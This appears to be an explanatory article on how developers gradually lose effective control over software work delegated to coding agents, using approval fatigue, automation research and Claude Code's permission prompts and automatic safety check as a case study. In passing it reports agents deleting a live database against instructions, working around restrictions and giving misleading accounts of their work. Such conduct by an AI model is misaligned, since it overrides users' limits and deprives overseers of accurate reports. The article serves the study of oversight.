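# Gradual loss of human control in software work delegated to AI agents

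## How software work is delegated to AI agents and checked

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software goal, plans the work, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it stops. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and GitHub Copilot are two of the most widely used. In delegation, programmers give the agent a task of several steps and the authority to carry them out. People keep the job of oversight, which means watching, judging, stopping and correcting what the agent does. They can lose some control over a project without choosing to give it up, because they can keep the full right to refuse changes while reading less, understanding less or stepping in later.

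In an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals by Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in its 2025 survey (*Agents on a leash*, 2026). Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Such surveys reach only people who choose to answer, but published code also shows agent use rising. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports traces of agents in 72 to 76% of nearly 12,800 projects created on the code-hosting site GitHub after August 2025, against 26 to 33% of older ones. These traces include agents' configuration files and their names on saved changes. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, so the share in a bank or a hospital is probably lower. The traces show that somebody used an agent, but not how closely anybody checked its work.

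### One task from request to release

Suppose a developer at a small company asks an agent to add a routine feature to the company's website, a page where customers can reset their passwords. A customer types in an email address. The server creates a long random key, stores it with a time limit and emails a link that contains it. The customer follows the link and picks a new password, and the server deletes the key so that nobody can use it again. A mistake in almost any of these steps could let a stranger into someone's account.

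A developer can limit what an agent can do before giving it a task. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers worked. Some spent a lot of time on settings, such as a file of standing instructions for the agent or a list of things it must never delete. For the reset page, such a file might require the agent to use the company's existing email service and bar it from the customer database. Others kept the default settings. One used an agent that another team had set up, and had no say in which AI model it ran on.

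The developer then gives the agent an instruction, such as "Add a page where customers can reset a forgotten password." This leaves out how long the reset link should work and what the page should show when nobody has registered the email address. If the page shows "no such account", a stranger can use it to find out who is a customer. An experienced colleague would fill in these gaps or ask. The developers in the interviews said that agents often fill them badly, and that it is hard to know beforehand how much detail an agent needs.

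Many agents can write a plan before they edit any files, and the developer can approve, change or reject it. Correcting a sentence in a plan takes much less work than correcting finished code, and the interviewed developers put real effort into this stage. They split work into small pieces, questioned the agent's choices and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. Several of them later treated the approved plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, as Dhanorkar and colleagues also found. This is a weaker check than it looks, because the code may not enforce a one-hour limit on the link even if the plan includes one.

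Once the plan is settled, the agent reads the existing log-in code, creates and changes files, and runs commands. The developer sets the agent's autonomy, which is how far it can get before a person must approve, answer or check something. At low autonomy, the agent often stops at a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve one action before it runs. For example, it might ask to run the command that adds a column to the table of customers. The developer sees that one command and can refuse it, but has to remember how it fits with everything before it. In the April survey by Stack Overflow, 60% of respondents blocked agents from making system changes without approval. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes an "approval fatigue" in which users stop paying close attention to the prompts.

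Developers can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, but those interviewed rarely did. They glanced at the log, or grew suspicious when a run took unusually long. Such light monitoring was reasonable for their small, quick tasks, but it would be less so for an agent that works for hours.

Next the agent runs tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. One test might request a reset, follow the link and log in with the new password. The agent often writes both the tests and the code, so a single oversight can affect both. If the agent never considered that someone might use a link twice, the code will allow it and the tests will still pass. Developers in the interviews still relied on passing tests as evidence that the code was correct, because reading test results is much faster than reading code. One of them argued that nobody would need to look at the code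 at all if people took full responsibility for the tests, though that is a demanding condition. An easier check is to try the page by hand, requesting a link and trying to use it twice.

The agent's changes go into a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the project, which shows the lines added, altered or removed. In code review, someone other than the author reads and judges the pull request. The reviewer may be a person or another AI system. When one person wrote a change and another reviewed it, two people knew something about it. When an agent writes the change, the developer who gave the instruction may be the only person to read the code, and starts with little prior knowledge of it. Developers vary a lot in how closely they check. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they read and approved every line, because coworkers relied on them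 to know how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Corrections add to the reviewer's work, because an agent told to fix one thing may alter others, and a careful reviewer then has to start again.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Some properties of code are harder to verify than others. Anyone can see that a reset page loads and sends an email, but to confirm that the key is unpredictable, a reviewer has to know which random-number function the code should call.

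The last step is the release, when the team puts the new code on the servers that customers use. People can still hold the code back, give it to a few customers first, or return to the previous version if something goes wrong. Returning to the previous version doesn't undo harm already done, such as a stranger taking over an account or, without a backup, a faulty command wiping customer records. Many developers keep agents away from this stage. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of AI users used AI to write code in areas they knew, and 20% used it to release, run or repair live systems.

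### From single suggestions to whole tasks

Before agents, AI coding tools mostly did code completion: as the programmer typed, the tool proposed the next line or few lines, which the programmer accepted or rejected. Many people accepted bad suggestions, but each one was short and appeared in a file the programmer was already writing. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), the earlier GitHub study by Robbes and colleagues, agents arrived in 2024, their use grew rapidly in 2025, and their contributions are larger than those of human programmers. A person now has more work to judge in each decision, and makes that decision later in the process than with code completion.

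Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using an AI model to classify the decisions in each. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each instruction led Claude to take about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

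Leaving most execution decisions to an agent is not by itself a loss of control. Someone who hires a builder also decides what to build and leaves most decisions about how to build it to the builder. In Anthropic's data, users whom the model rated as experts in their task set off about 12 actions per instruction, against five for novices, and their sessions succeeded more often. So the people who delegated most per instruction were the ones best able to judge the result, which is evidence against a loss of control. But safety can depend on an execution decision, such as the line of code that deletes a used key. Anthropic also left out sessions that run without a person in the conversation. These make up a substantial share of use, and one would expect them to have the least supervision.

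Some developers now run several agents at once. In the April 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 69% of respondents used a single agent, 17% used several specialised ones, and 16% used agents that overlap or coordinate. In the same survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, which suggests that most developers still intend to stay involved. The answers don't measure how well they do so, because someone who skims every change would answer the same way as someone who studies each one.

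### What earlier research on automation found

The worry that people make poor supervisors of machines that usually work is much older than coding agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote its classic statement, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, and then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mainly to watch that the system is working and to take over when it is not.

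Automation makes both taking over and monitoring harder. Operators who no longer run the process by hand lose the skill, and they find it difficult to recall knowledge they don't use. Yet they usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. The first supervisors of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it manually, but their successors never had that practice. Citing earlier laboratory studies, Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

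If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, a human has no clear basis for choosing which of them to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

Only some of this carries over to software. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, while a pull request waits until somebody reads it. The half-hour limit applies to watching a quiet display, and reading code is more like proofreading. The points about skill and knowledge transfer better because they don't depend on speed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony already applies to AI agents, and that long use of them weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Their position paper takes part of its evidence from other uses of AI, such as essay writing,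 so it makes such a decline plausible among programmers but doesn't measure it.

Automation complacency, one of three more specific failures named in later research, is the decline in people's watchfulness over a system that usually works. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A developer who writes other code while an agent builds the reset page is in that position. After thirty sound pull requests, the developer may only glance at the thirty-first. This isn't necessarily laziness, since attention is limited and the other work visibly needs it.

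Automation bias means accepting a system's suggestion although it is wrong, and it can happen even when the person looks carefully. For example, a reviewer who has read in the agent's summary that the link expires after an hour may not notice that the code lacks the time check. The risk is greater when reviewers work in an unfamiliar language, because they have little knowledge with which to question code that looks right. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about releasing a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". The feature worked, and nothing in the interview suggests a fault.

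In the out-of-the-loop problem, people who move from doing a task to watching it lose track of its current state, and are then slow or clumsy when they must take over. According to Bainbridge, plant operators who ran processes by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing before they took over. One of the interviewed software developers wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, to code that an agent had written, and first spent quite a bit of time working out how the code was put together. If reset emails stop arriving one evening, a developer in that position can still switch back to the previous version, provided the fault came with the latest release. Otherwise, they have to understand the code before they can repair it.

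## What it means to lose control by degrees

The company with the password-reset page always keeps the right to refuse the agent's code. That right is nominal control, the formal power to approve, refuse or stop. Effective control is the practical ability to notice that something is wrong, stop it and fix it. People have lost control of a system when they no longer have effective control over it or its effects, whether temporarily or permanently, even if a person's name is still on every approval.

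In economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws a similar distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less about the matter usually won't, for fear of choosing something worse. The subordinate then has the real authority. A boss with too much to oversee approves many projects that a better-informed boss would reject.

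Whether someone reads the code is therefore a poor test of control. Suppose a manager at the company reads none of it, but a tester tries to break into the reset page, new versions go to a few customers first, complaints about stolen accounts reach the manager the same day, and an engineer who knows the log-in system is on call. The manager has a fair chance of learning about a fault and getting it fixed. A reviewer who opens forty pull requests in an afternoon and approves them all has a much smaller chance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the same point about the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision but does so without judgement is not overseeing the system, and a person who actually monitors the system without approving each decision may oversee it better.

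According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval becomes largely a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene, and a way to change the outcome. Software reviewers usually have the authority, since it comes with their accounts, but they are more likely to lack time and evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that oversight also depends on whether anyone could detect the error at all, and even a skilled, patient reviewer cannot see some faults.

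Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant, and over what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that losing it at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. A developer may have no idea how the agent's code generates the reset key while the company still gets what it wants, because customers can log in and strangers can't. Control can also be lost only at the higher level, when each developer understands their own files but nobody understands how the files work together.

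### Degrees of loss, and where software work falls

Most writing on loss of control is about far larger events. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to put a cost on. They distinguished three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They set the border between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, based on a US government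 threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

Everyday software work falls almost entirely under what Stix and colleagues call deviation. One of their examples is a coding agent that wiped a live database despite instructions to change nothing. They don't count this as loss of control, because the damage was limited and regaining control was simple. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this would cover the deleted database, but Stix and colleagues argue that the code's drafters probably didn't mean it so broadly.

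A threshold of $1.4 billion suits a government deciding what to prepare for, but it is less useful to a single company, which can go bankrupt over a tiny fraction of that. The severity and persistence scales also become one in practice, because Stix and colleagues estimated both from the same economic figure. Their graph has no place for a small firm that can never again maintain its own booking system, a loss that is trivial for the country but permanent for the firm. They do call loss of control a "creeping problem", since it may be hard to say when it happened, and they suggest that some deviations could be early warnings of something worse. A year later, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reported the first real bounded losses, all involving agents that AI companies were running internally.

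The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by evading the software that monitors it. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop overseeing because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check. Most of what can go wrong gradually in a software project is passive, as when a developer who has approved thirty pull requests approves the next one without properly checking it. An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task looks more like active loss on a small scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "loss of control" for cases where regaining it would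 be extremely costly or impossible, and treats the unwanted behaviour of present systems as a reliability problem. By that definition, a company could be unable to fix its own website for weeks and still not have lost control.

### Gradual disempowerment is a claim about whole societies

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another slow loss, in which humanity as a whole loses most of its influence over its future. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they depend on human labour and thought. A state has less reason to listen to its citizens, for example, if its taxes come from AI profits rather than from their work. As AI replaces people, strikes and consumer choices have less effect, and a loss of influence in one area speeds up the loss in others. They think the loss could be permanent.

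Either process can happen without the other. A company could check its agents' code thoroughly and employ almost nobody, which would keep its software under control but still add to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A hobbyist can lose all control of a private project with no effect on society. In a software project, people lose the ability to judge and correct a piece of work, whereas in society they lose the leverage that comes from being needed. Competition plays a large role in both accounts because anyone who slows down to check falls behind. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Losing control of a software project doesn't depend on that assumption, since it could happen with agents that already exist.

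### Instructions nobody questions, and who takes the blame

The American telephone executive Chester Barnard wrote in the 1930s that employees have a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they carry out without consciously questioning the authority behind them, according to a summary by the management website Managers-Net. No large organisation could function if its members debated every order. But *Barnard's Regret* reports that nearly two decades after his main book, he came to believe that moral responsibility might guide people in organisations better than executive authority does.

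*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies Barnard's idea to AI agents. An agent's zone is wide because the agent complies with any request that doesn't trip a safety rule. Asked for clear error messages, it may make the reset page display "no such account" without flagging the risk. If one agent passes work to a second and the second to a third, the misunderstanding is passed along too. The paper proposes agents that challenge a request, or ask a person about it, when it is permitted but ambiguous in its context. Reviewers can develop a similar zone of changes they approve without thinking. This stretches Barnard's term, which was about orders from above, but it fits the situation where the agent accepts the instruction and the reviewer accepts the result without question.

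If that change later does harm, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how this happens in accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed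 the control room, and the managers had known for weeks that pipes were clogging.

The same could happen under European law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", who answers for failures they could not realistically prevent. Fink also warns that more human oversight may come with fewer other safeguards. A company that can name the person who approved each change has settled who is responsible, and may feel less need to ask whether that person had the time and information to find problems.

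### How control could fall without a decision

The worry about software projects comes down to four premises:

1. Each time people relax their checking, the agent's past success makes it reasonable.
2. The agent's output outgrows what people can check.
3. People who check less understand less.
4. Taking the work back becomes more and more costly.

If all four hold, people can lose much of their effective control without anyone deciding to give it up. This can happen even if the AI is not hostile and the developers are careful.

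Aghion and Tirole's model shows why relaxing can be rational. Say the boss's preferred project is worth *B*. With probability *E*, the boss learns enough to choose it. Otherwise the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, which comes with probability *e* and is worth on average a fraction *α* of *B*. Before subtracting the cost of learning, the boss can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*.

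Being informed is worth *B* × (1 − *eα*) more to a boss than being uninformed, where *B* is the value of the best option, *e* is how often the subordinate delivers, and *α* is the value of the subordinate's proposals as a share of *B*. If the subordinate delivers half the time and the proposals are worth 80% of the best option, the difference is 60% of *B*. If both figures rise to 95%, it falls to about 10%, so a boss who spends less effort on checking the better subordinate is acting sensibly.

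Testing whether real teams relax for this reason would require their fault rates before and after they cut back on checking, and evidence that they knew those rates when they did it. A team that stopped checking without any record to go on was careless, and a rule might be enough to fix that. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes overconfidence from past performance among the ways a controller can fail. Its list comes from a hazard analysis in which a language model helped generate the scenarios, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

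### When a check pays: an illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a check takes 30 minutes and catches 80% of faults, and that each missed fault leads to 1,000 minutes of repairs and apologies. If 5% of the agent's changes are faulty, checking one change saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 minutes of that later work, which is more than the check takes. If a better agent lowers the fault rate to 1%, the check saves 8 minutes but still takes 30. The break-even point is a fault rate of 3.75%.

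Now let output rise from 100 changes to 1,000 as the fault rate falls.

| | 100 changes, 5% faulty, all checked | 1,000 changes, 1% faulty, all checked | 1,000 changes, 1% faulty, none checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults made | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Faults missed | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Minutes spent checking | 3,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Minutes lost to missed faults | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost per change, in minutes | 40 | 32 | 10 |

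A team that follows this calculation stops checking changes. The time it spends on each change drops from 40 minutes to 10, and the faults that reach customers rise from 1 to 10. Given these numbers, this is the right decision, and the team may be well satisfied with ten times the output for nine extra faults. But the calculation depends on three assumptions.

This calculation assumes that losses are bounded, and that the team loses about 1,000 minutes to every missed fault. Suppose one fault in a hundred instead lets a thief into the whole customer database and loses the team a million minutes, roughly nine years of one person's work. The average loss per missed fault is then about 11,000 minutes, and a check saves about 88, so checking is worthwhile again even at a 1% fault rate. The team may not learn this from experience, because at that rate such a disaster happens only about once in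 10,000 changes.

It also assumes that faults are independent. People tend to make different mistakes, while an agent may repeat the same one wherever the same situation comes up. An average of ten faults per thousand changes could mean ten in every batch of a thousand, or none in nine batches and a hundred in the tenth. In the uneven case, the team sees a long clean record just before the bad batch. A hundred copies of one security hole may also do more harm than a hundred unrelated bugs, because an attacker who finds one can exploit the others in the same way.

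The team also needs to know the fault rate after it stops checking. It learned the 1% figure by checking, and without checks it sees only the faults that cause obvious problems. If the agent moves on to harder tasks and the rate climbs back to 5%, a thousand changes contain 50 faults, and the team has no figure showing that it should start checking again. It could check 100 of the 1,000 changes at random, which would take the same 3,000 minutes as before. It would catch about four faults in that sample at a 5% fault rate, and about one at 1%. The calculation counts each of those checks as a loss of 22 minutes because it leaves out the value of knowing the rate.

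### Volume, understanding and the cost of going back

A company can buy more agent output, but its reviewers read no faster than before. Management researchers call the number of workers one manager can handle the "span of control". Tomašev and colleagues want an equivalent figure for AI, the number of agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Chin and colleagues describe a general failure in which too many small disturbances at once overwhelm whoever has to deal with them. Automated tests, limits on what an agent can touch and closer attention to risky changes let people check more work in the same reading time, so a rising number of pull requests per reviewer is weak evidence that oversight is failing. A better test would be to plant known faults among the changes and see whether reviewers catch fewer of them as volume grows. *From Language Models to World-Acting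 Systems* (2026) argues for measuring oversight in a similar way, by detection, quality of intervention, time, mental workload and recovery.

Developers also learn a system by checking it, so those who check less should know it less well. Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight may reinforce itself if inattentive human feedback is used to train later systems. To test whether checking less weakens developers' knowledge, researchers could have two groups maintain similar software with agents for several months, one reading every change and the other only a few. They would then take the agents away and time how long each group needs to find a planted fault. The result is uncertain, because developers who skip routine code might spend the time on the overall design and understand the system better.

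If understanding does fade, the calculation changes. Suppose that after a year of light checking, a review takes 60 minutes and catches 40% of faults. Checking is now worthwhile only when more than 15% of changes are faulty. If the agent's fault rate rose back to 5%, the rate at which checking used to be worthwhile, a check would take 60 minutes and save only 20. By its own calculation, the team would be right to go on without checking.

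Taking work back from an agent gets harder as the project comes to depend on it. Customers use the new features, managers have planned for the higher output, and the company may not have replaced developers who left. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that shutting an agent down or restoring an earlier version may not help once it has taken irreversible actions, and that oversight can be expensive enough to cancel the benefit of an autonomous agent. But agents can also explain unfamiliar code and rewrite it quickly, which might make it easier to change course than it was with old human-written code. A company could test this by picking a component, forbidding the use of the agent that built it, and measuring how long a repair takes. If that time stays flat while the share of agent-written code rises, taking work back is not getting harder for that company.

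Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the premises affect different parts of that loop. A team that checks less senses less. As its understanding fades, it makes worse decisions, and it doesn't intervene when doing so is too difficult. The argument is weaker when a team keeps any of these abilities. A team that checks little but still understands its software can resume checking, and a team that has lost its understanding can still return to an earlier version if it kept one that works.

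### Is this just ordinary delegation?

People in charge have always approved things they did not examine. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions, and in their model even the best organisation is, in a sense, always overloaded. Few would say that shareholders have lost control of a company because they don't read its contracts. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) applies to agents the institutional practice of approving rules instead of individual actions. An agent could act freely within an approved range, ask at its edge, and beyond it either stop or pass the matter to someone with more authority. More serious actions would require greater certainty that the rules allow them. Someone who takes this view can welcome a fall in the number of pull requests that people read.

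Much of this objection is right, so unread code alone doesn't prove that control has been lost. But according to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), theories of delegation assume that the organisation sets and can revise its own decision limits through incentives, monitoring and internal controls. The paper also warns that a system which selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still give final approval.

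Agents meet these conditions less well than employees in some respects. An employee who ships dangerous code risks their reputation or job, and nothing comparable restrains an agent, although its supplier can lose a customer. An employee also usually remembers why they wrote something and may mention a doubt without being asked. Agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, but they can also leave a far more complete log than any employee would. Delegation to people fails too, for instance when the only engineer who understood the payment system resigns. The difference from ordinary delegation is therefore one of degree and depends on whether people could still notice a problem and change the arrangement. The company with the reset page has delegated the work if it can find out that its links have stopped expiring and get someone to repair them,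 but it has lost control of the page if it can do neither, regardless of who approved the pull request.

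## Approving an agent's actions one by one: the case of Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default could read files freely but needed a person's approval to change a file or run any command except a few harmless ones, such as those that display text. A developer whose agent was building the password-reset page would approve the new column in the customer table, then the change to the log-in code, then each run of the tests.

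Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, warned that so many prompts could lead to approval fatigue. Anthropic's remedy at the time was a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely but can't reach the rest of the computer. Anthropic found that sandboxes cut the number of prompts by 84% in its own use. They also protect the computer when nobody is paying attention. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes take a lot of upkeep and don't suit tasks that need the internet or the rest of the machine.

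### Users switch the prompts off

Claude Code also has a setting that skips all permission checks, and Anthropic put the word "dangerously" in the setting's name. In *How I handle automated programming*, an independent engineer describes adopting it in stages. The engineer stopped writing code after Anthropic released a new model in September 2025, stopped reviewing it after the November model, and turned off the permission prompts after the next one. At each step, the engineer asked, "Why am I the limiting factor here?" This is one person's account, and the engineer chose each step deliberately, but each step followed an improvement in the agent, as expected from the argument about gradual loss of control.

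Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a similar pattern among Claude Code users in general. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. The longest runs, timed from when the agent starts working until it stops, also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before declining somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

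Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that over 90% of even experienced users' runs proceed without intervention. A run of 45 seconds may need no correction, so this isn't necessarily neglect. At Anthropic, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

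The rise in interruptions could happen even if people were watching less. A user who sees prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user who doesn't has to interrupt it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. They were also heavy users, who may have trusted the agent more from the start. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

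When Anthropic had an AI model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found similar reasons. Of these, 65% stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

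So experienced users seem to keep directing the work, and interrupting is probably better for that than approving each command. It is less clear that they would stop a dangerous command. A developer who interrupts an agent building the wrong kind of reset page may lose a few minutes, but a command that deletes customer records may finish before anyone reacts. To find out how much protection interruptions give, Anthropic would need to count how many came before a harmful action and how many came after.

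### An automatic check becomes the default

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an optional setting between approving every action by hand and letting the agent act without approval. In this setting, an AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode was first available as a preview to some customers, then to all users from July.

Some low-risk actions skip the check, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, where a person can later review and reverse the change. Most other actions, including most commands, go through a quick first pass that tends to block. If that pass flags an action, the model reasons about it at more length before deciding. It checks whether the user authorised that particular action, not just whether it would help with the task. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the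 agent to delete branches, which are separate lines of work on the code, from a server that colleagues share. The check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. The permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

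In tests of the early version, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. The check also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip permissions.

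Less than five months after the preview, auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had chosen another default might see one prompt asking whether to switch, while large companies on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. A user who never opened the settings would thus go from approving nearly every action to approving very few without choosing to.

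Whether such users lost effective control depends on how they had been handling the prompts. Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the check does better than a typical user, which is consistent with its earlier warning about careful users.

### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex. This can't be inferred from the approval rate alone, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. The automatic check, which doesn't get tired, let through about 99.6% of the ordinary actions in Anthropic's sample, a higher rate than the users'.

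Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of them. This shows that people don't accept everything Claude Code proposes. It is weaker evidence that they catch dangerous actions, since a developer may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. Plans are also easier to judge than permission prompts. They arrive before the work starts, in ordinary language, while the developer is thinking about the task. A permission prompt arrives in the middle of other work and often contains a single line of code.

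*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents present their requests. The most common prompt in products, a raw command on one line, gives the user the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give the most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts gave them too little information, with some reports in both groups. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script may show the script's name but not what the script will do, so reading the prompt carefully doesn't help much.

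However, approving the plan can't replace approving the actions. A developer who accepts "store each reset key with a time limit" hasn't considered what the agent might do if the database rejects the change. The agent might delete the customer table and rebuild it, and the developer couldn't have predicted that from the plan.

Many users had also given standing permissions, which let an agent repeat a type of action without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and that another 43% allowed general-purpose tools such as the Python programming language. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A standing permission to run the project's tests is sensible, but a permission to run any Python program covers almost everything an agent might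 do. In auto mode, the new default, Claude Code ignores these very broad permissions and checks commands that no person would have seen, which restores a safeguard these users had removed.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

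People refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people refused 6 that the check allowed. The check also blocked the other 137 commands that people refused.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
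| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the check, or about 5%. If they had done as well on these as on the whole set, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that the check misses seem to be harder for people too. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Reviewers this inattentive add almost nothing to the check, though more careful ones might add a lot.

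The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This pattern would be expected from approval fatigue, but it is strong evidence only if the research company placed the dangerous prompt at random. Otherwise, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

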